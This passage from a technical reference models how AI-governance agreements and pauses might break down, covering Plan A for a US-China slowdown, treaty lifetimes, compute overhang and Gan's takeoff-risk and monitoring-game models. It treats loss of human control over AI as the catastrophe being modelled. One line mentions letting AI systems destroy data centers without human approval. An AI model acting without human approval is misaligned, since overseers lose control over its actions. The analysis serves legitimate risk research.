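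The results also depend on whether the model calculates the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years or before the milestone. Kulkarni and colleagues call the corresponding quantity for a computer the probability of dynamic failure, meaning that the system fails before it finishes the job. With the original hazards, the chance of a catastrophe before the milestone is 30.2% for fixed governance, 31.7% for switching and 32.6% for the rising trend. These figures are close because strict rules cut the yearly hazard to a fifth but make each unit of progress take four times as long, so the risk per unit of progress falls only from 5% to 4%. Strict rules that slowed progress without making each year safer would have raised the risk of a catastrophe before the milestone.

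### A temporary shock

A policy shock can fade without any formal repeal. Suppose that rules are loose, and that an accident raises strictness by 0.4 at the start of the run, after which the increase fades at a rate k of 0.25 a year. Half of it is gone after 2.8 years. The total effect is the area under the fading curve, measured in strictness-years, where one strictness-year is a year of fully strict rules:

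0.4/0.25 = 1.6 strictness-years

A permanent increase of the same size would add 0.4 × 20 = 8 strictness-years over 20 years, five times as much. The total for a fading shock is its size divided by its rate of fading, k, so an error in k matters as much as a proportional error in the shock's size.

The fading shock delays the milestone from 8 years to 9.1, and the permanent one delays it to 11.4. The chance of a catastrophe within 20 years falls from 63.2% to 60.8% with the fading shock and to 49.3% with the permanent one. A model that represents every burst of regulation after an accident as a lasting increase in strictness would therefore overstate both effects of a fading shock several times over. A shock in year 9 would come too late to delay the milestone, but it would still reduce the risk of a catastrophe in the years that follow.

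Repeated shocks can add up to something like a permanent rule. If shocks of this size arrived at random once every five years on average, strictness would average 1.6/5 = 0.32 in the long run, apart from a small correction for times when several shocks together would push it above 1.

### How to simulate the three mechanisms

A modeller can add reversals to a larger simulation with one of three short procedures. All three keep running totals of time, progress and H, and stop recording progress once it reaches 8.

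The first procedure draws the length of each policy spell directly. It is exact and fast when the transition rates are constant.

1. Toss a coin for the starting state.
2. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and set the length of the spell to −ln(u)/0.25 years.
3. If the remaining progress divided by the current speed is shorter than the spell, record the milestone date.
4. Add the spell's time, progress and hazard to the totals, switch to the other state and return to step 2, until the run has passed both the milestone and year 20. Count only the hazard from the first 20 years.

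For example, a run that starts under loose rules might draw 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first spell lasts 2.77 years and yields 2.77 units. The second lasts 4.82 years under strict rules and yields 1.20 units. The third would last 6.44 years, but the remaining 4.02 units take only 4.02 years, so the run reaches the milestone after 11.6 years. The method extends to more than two states. *On estimation for Brownian motion governed by telegraph process* (2018) describes a version in which a second random draw, after each stay in the main state, determines which of two other states comes next. A model of AI policy could use such a draw to determine whether a strict rule is replaced by a weaker one or by none.

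The second procedure moves forward one month at a time. It suits models that already run in monthly steps, and it lets the repeal rate change with an election, an accident or the actions of another country.

1. At the start of each month, add one twelfth of the current yearly speed and hazard to the totals.
2. Calculate the chance of repeal during the month as 1 − exp(−rate/12). For a rate of 0.25 a year it is 2.06%.
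3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and switch to the other state if the number is below that chance.

The formula in step 2 is an approximation if rules can come back. Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón (2017), in *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities*, explain the problem for medical models, in which a patient may fall ill and die within one step. Here the exact chance that a strict rule has been replaced by a loose one a month later is 2.04%, because a few rules end and return within the month. With a one-year step, the formula gives 22.1% and the exact chance is 19.7%. Shorter steps reduce the error, although Jones and colleagues prefer exact formulas. Using the simple formula for every change works less well with more states. In their three-state example with high rates and long steps, it gives a negative probability of staying in the first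 state.

With the re-enactment rate set to zero, the second procedure can repeal strict rules but never restore them. This case also tests the code. If every run starts under strict rules, the average time to the milestone should be 11.0 years, because the strict period covers 1 unit of progress on average and each unit made under strict rules adds 3 years.

The third procedure handles shocks that fade, again in monthly steps.

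1. Multiply the current shock by exp(−0.25/12), or 0.979.
2. Draw a random number to decide whether a new shock arrives this month. If one does, add 0.4.
3. Add the shock to the usual level of strictness, and reset the total to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.
4. Calculate the month's speed and hazard from the resulting strictness, and add one twelfth of each to the totals.

In all three procedures, the simplest way to estimate the risk is to decide at random in each run whether a catastrophe happens, then count the catastrophes. With 10,000 runs, that estimate has a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is too large to reliably distinguish the 44.3% risk for switching from the 45.1% for a steady average. Averaging 1 − exp(−H) over the same runs cuts the standard error to about a tenth of a point. For the mean milestone date, 10,000 runs are enough without this change,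 because the standard error is about two weeks.

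## Plan A and the chance that a US-China agreement breaks down

The repeal rates in the small model were round numbers. Estimates of real rates are rare, but the AI Futures Project thinks an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. The team designed its proposal with that risk in mind.

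### The agreement and its timetable

The AI Futures Project sets out a strategy called Plan A in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at almost everything) arrives in 2040 under Plan A, but would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not acted. Larsen, one of the six authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development under the plan would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

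The agreement begins in 2029, after a US presidential election dominated by AI. Both countries declare their compute, and the world stops training new models for about a year while negotiators work out the rules. Training resumes in January 2030. From then on, frontier companies must publish their algorithms and training code but keep the trained models secure, and governments can agree to ban techniques they consider too dangerous. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035. Development then pauses, and it restarts in 2040 only because researchers have become very confident that they can make superintelligence safe.

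Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* that controlling new chips is the easy part, because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Almost all of these companies and factories are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two, so the US and Chinese governments could order them to supply only licensed customers.

Plan A restricts algorithms much more than compute because a secret project could use a published algorithm, while inspectors can monitor data centers. Extra compute also lets developers use AI designs that are safer but less efficient, such as models that reason in readable text. Total compute therefore keeps growing throughout the slowdown, which matters a great deal if the agreement fails, because developers would then have more of it than when the slowdown began.

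### From a ten-year estimate to a yearly hazard

With a constant repeal hazard h, the chance that the deal is still intact after ten years is exp(−10h). Setting this to the team's estimate of 0.5 gives

h = ln(2)/10 = 0.069

or 6.9% a year. This is a hand calculation, and the constant hazard is an assumption. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, puts the team's ten-year figure at roughly 48%, which would lower the hazard only to 6.5%.

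At 6.9% a year, the deal has a 71% chance of surviving its first five years and a 47% chance of surviving the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. The average length of a slowdown that governments plan to keep for ten years is

(1 − exp(−10h))/h = 7.2 years

The US-China agreement fails within ten years in half of the runs, and in those runs it lasts 4.4 years on average. A model that fixes the slowdown at ten years leaves out all of these runs.

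Lifland, another of the plan's authors, puts the risk of decline within five years at roughly 35–40%, with wide error bars. A constant hazard of 6.9% a year gives only 29%. This estimate and the earlier one can both be right if the hazard falls over time. Using the middle of Lifland's range, the hazard would be 9.4% a year for the first five years and 4.5% a year for the next five. The table compares this path with two constant hazards.

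| Yearly hazard | Intact after 5 years | Intact in 2035 | Intact in 2040 | Average length of a planned ten-year slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% throughout | 71% | 66% | 47% | 7.2 years |
| 9.4% for five years, then 4.5% | 63% | 60% | 48% | 6.8 years |
| 9.4% throughout | 63% | 57% | 36% | 6.5 years |

The hazard could fall for two reasons. Deals that were weak from the start would fail early and leave the stronger ones, as happens in the small model. Better AI might also help governments develop technology that stabilizes the deal, such as improved verification. Lifland thinks this is more likely than not but is unsure, since AI progress could be destabilizing in other ways.

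Lifland attributes about half of the 50% risk to the deal dissolving and half to the deal surviving in a badly weakened form. A model that sends every failed deal back to unrestricted development would exaggerate the effect of the second outcome. Adding a third state for a weakened deal fixes this. If the hazard is split evenly between the two outcomes and nothing changes after the first failure, a planned ten-year slowdown consists on average of 7.2 years of the full deal, 1.4 years of a weakened deal and 1.4 years of no deal. If the weakened deal restrains development half as much as the full deal, this is equivalent to 7.9 years of the full deal.

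### Treaty lifetimes as evidence

Supporters of Plan A point out that treaties do not last forever, citing the START agreements, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and fell apart after about thirty years. At a hazard of 6.9% a year, an agreement has only a one in eight chance of lasting that long, so the team expects an AI agreement to be much more fragile than START was.

The first START treaty expired in December 2009 and its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011, so the United States and Russia went fourteen months without a START treaty in force. A one-way repeal hazard would treat the 2009 expiry as final. The time to failure also depends on how failure is defined. New START had been in force for fifteen years in early 2026, when, as the Quincy Institute noted, it was the last remaining bilateral treaty of its kind and was due to expire on February 5.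 But Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, after twelve years, and an estimate that counts serious degradation as failure would have to use the earlier date.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* lists three other abandoned agreements that had stabilized competition between East and West: the Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty. They lasted about 31, 19 and 15 years from taking effect until the United States or Russia first withdrew or suspended its participation. With New START's twelve years, that makes four failures in 77 treaty-years, or 5.2% a year, which implies a 41% chance of failure within ten years.

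This rough count is biased because it includes only treaties that failed. Adding two that remain in force, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, lowers the rate to 2.1% a year and the ten-year chance to 19%. The choice of treaties therefore changes the answer by more than a factor of two. None of the four treaties failed in its first decade, whereas Lifland puts most of the ten-year risk in the first five years.

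A less selective count could start from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) database at Uppsala University, which the centre has used to analyze 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021. Even a careful count would not show whether those treaties resemble Plan A. Nuclear limits did not restrict most of each country's economy, and neither side could have gained a decisive lead within weeks by breaking them. *Plan A* lists research for others to do, including looking into base rates "more seriously", considering how its proposal differs from historical agreements, and finding ways to make decline less likely.

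### Scaling under a deal or halting entirely

The risk of breakdown is the main reason Lifland prefers Plan A to a strategy the team calls Plan S, which halts frontier AI progress for at least several years. In the team's preferred version of Plan S, the halt lasts at least three to five years, and development then resumes much more slowly than under Plan A. If a deal broke down after three years, Plan S would have gained the world time but little useful work from AI, whereas under Plan A more capable AI would already have contributed a lot of safety research.

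A simple calculation with chosen numbers shows how the hazard can reverse the ranking. Suppose that researchers complete one unit of safety work a year during a halt planned for 25 years, and two units a year during a ten-year slowdown, because better AI helps them. If deals never fail, the halt produces 25 units and the slowdown 20. With a hazard of 6.9% a year, the halt produces an average of

(1 − exp(−25 × 0.069))/0.069 = 11.9 units

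before the deal fails or the plan ends, and the slowdown produces 2 × 7.2 = 14.4. The two are equal at a hazard of about 3.3% a year, which corresponds to a 28% chance of failure within ten years. The rough treaty counts above fall on both sides of that line.

The calculation leaves out the danger of scaling itself, which is the main argument for Plan S. Under Plan A, regulators must keep judging which systems are safe enough to build, and a mistake could be catastrophic. Lifland accepts that this risk is higher than under a halt. He thinks that if deals were very unlikely to weaken, the two plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better. Even then, he would want development to resume within roughly 30 to 100 years, because a long halt leaves the world exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects.

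Others doubt that the extra safety work would be worth much. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects people working with AI on the problem to converge on wrong answers. Soares still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a halt.

One of the plan's co-authors estimates a 95% chance of a great future after a ten-year slowdown that follows the scenario, 50% after a crude ten-year slowdown that applies harsh compute caps to everything, including safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. In this view, how a slowdown is run can matter more than how long it lasts. A governance variable that records only strictness would not distinguish the first two cases.

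These estimates describe slowdowns that last the full ten years. In an illustrative worst case, every breakdown would end badly. A 50% chance of breakdown would then reduce the chance of a great future to about 48% for the well-run slowdown and 25% for the crude one. The crude slowdown would still be slightly better than no slowdown, but it would be worse if the chance of breakdown rose above 60%. For the well-run slowdown, that threshold is 79%.

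The same co-author considers breakdown a bigger risk than a covert project, meaning a secret effort that overtakes the agreement or forces the other side to abandon it. The co-author estimates a 50% chance of breakdown in the first ten years and around a 20% chance of a covert project. The co-author thinks outcomes after a covert project would be about 1.3 times as bad, which is not enough to make up for its lower probability. A team member's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute.

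### The dry tinder dispute

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the compute built during the agreement could make a breakdown more dangerous than a race with no agreement. In the scenario, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses an estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes the intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore run 5² = 25 times faster, and a process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would run 5⁴ = 625 times faster, and the same process would take less than a day.

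Because of this overhang, the date of a breakdown matters. At a constant hazard of 6.9% a year from the start of 2029, the deal has a 24% chance of failing before 2033 and a 29% chance of failing between 2033 and 2040. More than half of these failures would come after compute had grown at least 100-fold.

The most extreme speeds are doubtful. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some research takes calendar time that more chips can't shorten, such as a week's wait for a result. If, for illustration, 5% of the year's work consisted of such waiting, the explosion would take 32 days after a breakdown in 2033 and 19 days after one in 2040. That would still be dangerously fast, but the additional compute from the late 2030s would make much less difference.

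Unused algorithms would also accumulate, because companies would publish their research even when regulators banned its use. A country that left the deal could then quickly apply every banned technique. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire enough compute for a rapid intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks this would make the deal less stable, since each side would fear a secret attempt by the other and have a reason to move first. On this argument the repeal hazard would rise as the overhang grew, whereas Lifland's estimates imply a falling hazard, and a model with a constant rate would not show this disagreement.

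The team knew of the problem, and its plan includes a response called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China puts its own in Canada. Chips stop working unless they receive encrypted messages from the other country. If the deal ended, each side would destroy its own data centers before the other could seize them, and both would fall back on a smaller stock of chips they had set aside. The co-author who gave the estimates above thinks sites farther from the rival would either make a war over the data centers more likely or leave the compute standing because destroying it would cost too much.

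Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat to destroy both countries' data centers. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to choose between racing and losing its own data centers along with America's. Destroying the compute would probably not help China win, because the United States could already have copied its newest models and would hold more of the chips set aside. Chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. Presidents change, and support for the slowdown might fade. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying an economy. One possible fix is to let reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval.

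The threat could also create new reasons to end the deal. Friedman warns that the data centers would be valuable hostages that a government might seize or sabotage before it lost them, or destroy after a false alarm. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, raises the possibility that China would deliberately cripple everyone's compute if its economy depended less on chips than America's.

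As an alternative, Davidson would ban new data centers and chip factories at first and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Governments could add hardware later if software progress proved too hard to make safe, but they would be very reluctant to destroy hardware they had already built. However, software leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do, and developers would have less compute to use for safer designs. The team would like someone to write a scenario in which Plan A mainly limits compute, and notes that this version might be easier to enforce.

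Davidson is broadly sympathetic to Plan A. How much the objection matters depends on how dangerous a race would be without any deal. If a race were 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. If the risk were 10% and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the overhang could create the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. A simulation needs both the repeal hazard and the risk after repeal as a function of the compute built by then.

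### Doubts that governments would make or keep the deal

According to Friedman, individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. If those are the odds that governments sign the agreement, a 6.9% hazard implies a 1–7% chance that they sign it and keep it intact until 2040. Friedman argues that the United States and China would struggle to find terms acceptable to both. The agreement would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Verification can detect a violation, but it cannot give a government a reason to keep its promise after its leaders, its technology or the balance of power have changed.

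Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take a harsher view of China's motives, arguing that Beijing favors international arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. In response to the general charge of naivety, Mowshowitz argues that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until both sides signed, and that governments adopted measures during Covid that almost nobody had expected a few months earlier. Mowshowitz does not endorse the plan but thinks it deserves serious work.

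Friedman would start with a smaller agreement that has narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that each side can reverse, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leadership. In a model, this agreement would be less strict than Plan A. It might also have a lower repeal hazard, and less would be lost if it were repealed.

Governments could also prepare to restore an agreement after it fails. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could lead to lasting international rules if governments had treaty texts ready. In the two-state chain, this would raise the enactment rate b. If governments restored failed deals at an illustrative rate of 0.25 a year, the chance that a deal is in force in 2040 would rise from 47% to 79%. But each gap between deals would last four years on average, and with the compute that Plan A allows, an intelligence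 explosion might take only a few weeks.

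## A takeoff model in which the pause can end early

A modeller can use a breakdown rate to estimate how long a pause will last. The danger after an early end depends on how much safety research labs have finished by then and how fast development resumes. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published four papers in October and November 2026 that share a model of the takeoff period with both factors.

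### Compute, capability, safety knowledge and hazard

Capability F follows the equation given at the start of this reference, dF/dt = φ(F) × R^ε, and runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. Compute doubles every six months whatever the rules are, and a lab uses part of it for safety research.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s), with y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

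Here s is the share of compute used for safety research and σ is the safety yield, the amount of knowledge a month of work adds when s is at its usual 5%. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns to safety compute. A lab that moved all its research compute into safety would have eleven times as much safety compute but would learn only 2.16 times as fast.

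The monthly hazard of a catastrophe is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The first term, the state hazard, is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, and it accumulates while the lab stays at that level. The second, the step hazard, is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly. Knowledge reduces both hazards in the same proportion at every later level of capability, so each additional 0.69 units of S halves them.

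In this model, a pause stops the step hazard while the state hazard continues. The pause reduces total risk if the knowledge gained during it lowers later risk by more than the waiting adds. If safety research produced nothing and compute stayed constant, a pause could only add risk.

### Where the numbers come from

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* takes its main inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which the risk is 75% in an 18-month takeoff and about 40% under a safety-case regime. The project gave those figures as illustrations and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

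Gan applies the 40% figure, which did not originally refer to a pause, to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which the lab keeps its usual safety share and compute does not grow. Gan then solves for the safety yield, σ, that produces this figure. The result is σ = 0.0861 a month, which means that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. No one has measured σ, and it determines most of the results that follow.

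Gan also assumes that the danger is concentrated at the end. Three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the upper half of the capability range, which the lab crosses in the last three months. At the start, the state hazard is only 0.235% a month, so a pause at that point adds little risk.

In the paper, a regulator wants to guarantee both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of at most 12 months in reaching any capability level, without knowing how productive safety research will be. The regulator commits to a rule at the start, and the lab follows it until the takeoff ends. The rule can respond to events in ways specified in advance, but no later government can cancel it. Under these conditions, Gan finds that a regulator can keep both guarantees if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the fitted value, and that no rule can keep both if it is less than 57% as productive.

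One policy that keeps both promises puts all compute into safety research for a year and then repeats the full-speed path with all the spare compute still in safety. Customers would get nothing from the lab until month 30. The paper counts this as a loss to customers equal to 13% of the value of five years of service. In practice it would also give customers and companies a reason to press for repeal, and the model does not include that pressure.

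### A pause that the next government can cancel

Gan's calibration equation can be extended to a pause of any length. Suppose the lab pauses for L months at the start, with compute frozen and the usual safety share, and then follows the full-speed path. The cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, has two parts. Waiting contributes

0.00235 × (1 − exp(−0.0861L))/0.0861

and the takeoff afterward contributes its original 1.386, which corresponds to a probability of 75%, multiplied by exp(−0.0861L). Adding them gives the probability of a catastrophe after a pause of L months:

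P(L) = 1 − exp(−(0.0273 + 1.359 × exp(−0.0861L)))

This returns 75% for no pause and 40% for 12 months, as it should. It gives 18.1% for 24 months and 8.5% for 36 months. A permanent pause would leave 2.7%, the danger of keeping the first model in use.

In Gan's model, a single country could not pause for 36 months, because a rival would catch up after about a year. The example therefore assumes that several governments pause together for 36 months, the length Gan uses when he studies agreements between countries.

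Gan's papers do not include a random repeal. The following calculation, made for this reference, adds one. Let r be the monthly repeal hazard. The expected probability of a catastrophe is then

∫ r × exp(−rL) × P(L) dL + exp(−36r) × P(36)

with the integral running from 0 to 36. The first term covers the runs in which the pause ends early and the second the runs in which it lasts the full 36 months. Two values of r serve as examples. A half-life of ten years, close to the Plan A team's estimate for its own agreement, gives r = 0.58% a month. An average life of four years, the value used in the small model above, gives r = 2.1% a month.

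| Pause planned for 36 months | Average length | Risk at the average length | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds | 36 months | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Ten-year half-life | 32.5 months | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Four-year mean life | 25.3 months | 16.5% | 23.3% |

Replacing the uncertain pause with a fixed one equal to its average length, as in the third column, understates the risk by about 3 points in one case and 7 in the other.

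The gap arises because the first months of a pause reduce risk much more than the last ones. The first year lowers the risk by 35 percentage points, the second by 22 and the third by less than 10. If half of all pauses ended after 12 months and half after 36, the average length would be 24 months, but the average risk would be 24%, compared with 18% for a pause certain to last 24 months. This is the same convexity as in the small model, but here it applies to the length of a pause.

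With a ten-year half-life, the pause reaches month 36 in 81% of runs and leaves a risk of 8.5%. In the other 19%, it ends after 17 months on average and leaves an average risk of 34%. These shorter pauses contribute 6.3 points of the 13.2% overall risk. A pause certain to last 29 months would leave the same overall risk. With a four-year mean life, the equivalent certain pause is 20 months.

Planning a longer pause does little to lower the risk if the pause can end early. If nothing could end it early, replacing a planned 36-month pause with a permanent one would lower the risk from 8.5% to 2.7%. With a mean life of four years, the same change would lower the risk only from 23.3% to 21.2%, because most of the danger comes from pauses that end long before month 36.

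The risks change with the calibration, but the order of the three cases does not. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also considers a less dangerous world, with a 25% risk at full speed and about 10% under the safety-case regime. In that world, the risk is 1.8% for a pause that always holds, 3.2% for one with a ten-year half-life and 6.1% for one with a four-year mean life. These risks are all much lower, but the pause with a four-year mean life now has more than three times the risk of a pause that always holds, compared with nearly three times before.

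Better safety research makes early repeal relatively more important. If labs moved their research compute into safety during the pause and so learned 2.16 times as fast, the three risks would be 1.4%, 4.4% and 11.3%. A firm pause would remove almost all of the risk, and nearly all of the risk in the last case would come from pauses that ended too soon.

The yield of safety research matters at least as much as the repeal rate, however. If safety research were half as productive and the risk at full speed were still 75%, a 36-month pause that always held would leave a risk of 29%, more than the fitted model gives for a pause with a four-year mean life. To improve the model's forecast, it would be better to measure the productivity of safety research before refining the estimate of political stability.

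### Why the takeoff is faster after a repeal

The frozen-compute formula leaves out overhang. In the rest of Gan's work compute keeps growing during a pause, 64-fold in three years.

Gan uses this growth to show that a lab can delay the takeoff and then repeat the original path exactly with a smaller share of its compute. A lab that starts a year late has four times the compute, so it can give capability research one eighth of it instead of one half. Gan calls this the replay identity. After a three-year delay, the lab would need less than 1%. It can put the rest into safety research or serving customers.

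The frozen-compute formula also applies if a lab replays the original path after a pause and keeps its usual safety share. Research compute at each stage is then what it would have been without the pause, so the risk is the same as if compute had stood still. The 8.5% risk for a 36-month pause can therefore also apply when a government lifts the pause and keeps a strict cap on research compute for another 18 months.

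A repeal would remove the cap along with the pause. If the lab went back to spending half its compute on capability research, the remaining takeoff would last

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × 2^(−L/12))

months. This follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates. At L = 0 it gives the original 18 months, and after a one-year pause it gives 11.2, so the pause delays TED-AI by only 5.2 months.

The last column of the next table was also calculated for this reference, using Gan's published hazard functions and the usual safety share throughout. As a check, the same method gives a risk of about 20% for a one-year pause that moves research compute into safety, which matches the paper's figure for a similar pause starting slightly later.

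| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Remaining takeoff | Risk if the lab replays the old path | Risk if research returns to half of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 12 months | 4 times | 11.2 months | 40% | 52% |
| 24 months | 16 times | 6.5 months | 18% | 28% |
| 36 months | 64 times | 3.6 months | 8.5% | 14% |

In this model, a fast takeoff reduces the state hazard because the lab spends fewer months at each dangerous level, but it also gives the lab less time to build safety knowledge before it reaches the most capable models. With the fitted yield, the second effect is larger, and a one-year pause leaves a risk of 52%, compared with 40% in the replay.

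Combining overhang with repeal raises the earlier figures further. If research's share of compute returns to half whenever the pause ends, early or on schedule, the expected risk is 14% for a pause that always holds, 19% for one with a ten-year half-life and 30% for one with a four-year mean life.

Gan's work on racing labs gives a reason to expect a return to full speed, but not independent evidence for it. In that paper, three competing labs each put half their compute into capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. Gan fits the strength of competition to make the labs choose one half, so the model cannot predict what they would choose after a repeal. It does suggest that voluntary restraint would be a weak substitute for the rule, because when one lab adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down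 only part of the way.

In this model a pause at the start always helps, even if it ends early and compute has piled up. Davidson, writing for Forethought, argued that a broken agreement could be worse than none. Gan's assumptions exclude that outcome for a pause at the start. The step hazard depends on the distance covered, not the speed, so crossing the capability range in 3.6 months is no more dangerous per step than crossing it in 18. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a one-year pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the lab would later spend less time at dangerous levels. The benefit disappears for pauses that start after month 12.8, when the AI model in use is already dangerous to keep running.

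*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges this limitation. If hazard rose more than in proportion to speed, catching up after a pause could add risk, which Gan calls the overhang worry. One practical reason to expect this is that people have less time to notice a warning sign in a takeoff that lasts a few weeks. The speedup may also be larger than Gan assumes. With his ε of one half, 64 times the compute makes research 8 times faster at the same level of capability. Davidson's fivefold speedup per tenfold increase in compute would make it 18 times faster. However, Gan takes compute growth as given, and an anticipation effect on chip purchases could make the overhang smaller.

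Gan also studies a requirement that takes the compute for extra safety research from customers and leaves capability research alone. Capability then arrives on its original dates, and ending the requirement releases no unused research capacity. The rule protects less, though, lowering the risk from 75% to 51% at his baseline budget for lost customer services.

Gan finds that a lab should do more of this safety work early, relative to the compute it gives customers, because early knowledge protects more of the takeoff. A chance of repeal would probably strengthen that case, since the knowledge would remain even if a later government cancelled the requirement. In the baseline, Gan assumes that knowledge gained on early models fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge were lost as capability rose, early work would be worth less and the best time for a pause could move later, leaving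 more of the safety research undone when a repeal came.

### An agreement that becomes harder to keep

So far the pause has ended at random. *Agreements Have a Clock* instead derives the pause's stability from what two countries, a leader and a follower, stand to gain by keeping or breaking it. Both pause capability research and continue safety research, but either could secretly restart capability research.

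The follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. Those ideas close 10.6% of the capability gap each month. They supply 81% of the follower's progress at first, but their contribution shrinks as the gap closes. The follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up, instead of six, if only the leader stopped.

While both countries observe the pause, the gap stays the same but the follower's compute keeps growing. A secret program launched later would therefore start with more research capacity and close the gap sooner. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. This is overhang again, but here it causes harm before the pause ends by shortening the time the leader has to respond.

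Gan assigns a value to each of the four outcomes a country compares. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each side, and an open race is worth 1.0. If one country breaks out while the other keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without monitoring, both would race even though both would prefer cooperation, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Monitoring can change this. Let m be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if a country were cheating, and let w be the response window, which is the follower's catch-up time when a response takes no time to organize. A cheater escapes notice for the whole window with probability exp(−mw). A cheater who is caught ends up in an open race. Cheating does not pay if

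exp(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Shorter windows therefore need more intensive monitoring.

Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556. Deterring cheating requires m to be at least 0.383 divided by the follower's catch-up time in months, so cooperation can work only while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to that value at month 18.9, after which enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains from cooperating.

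If monitoring costs half as much, the shortest workable window is 3.45 months and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, too little of the 36-month pause remains for a secret program to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the shortest workable window is 13.8 months and the agreement cannot work even on the first day.

In this model, monitoring that removes the incentive to start a secret program can still leave a high chance that one would succeed. At the start, the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence would catch a secret program within the window only 32% of the time. Keeping the chance of a successful breakout below, say, 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

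Several other assumptions move the date. Unless stated otherwise, the table uses the baseline monitoring cost.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Responding to a finding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would get 55% of control in an open race, not half | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
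| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |

The second-to-last change matters for the United States and China if their compute becomes more equal. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but starts six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, because its own research doesn't slow as the gap closes. Halving the monitoring cost would make an agreement between such countries possible at the start. Verified safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries will accept a higher monitoring cost and have less to gain by cheating.

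The example's payoffs assume that an open race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, but along the paths Gan simulates, a race that starts when the pause begins has an 80% chance. At that level of risk, a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to race is not believable and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation works until month 10.4. At a full-speed risk of 25%, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it fails almost immediately at the baseline monitoring cost and after 5.3 months at half that cost.

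Gan warns that the dates are boundaries that depend on the inputs, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He says the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence. In the game, which covers one review date at a time, findings are always true and public, and the countries cannot renegotiate. False alarms could make an agreement harder to keep, and the prospect of repeated renewals could make it easier.

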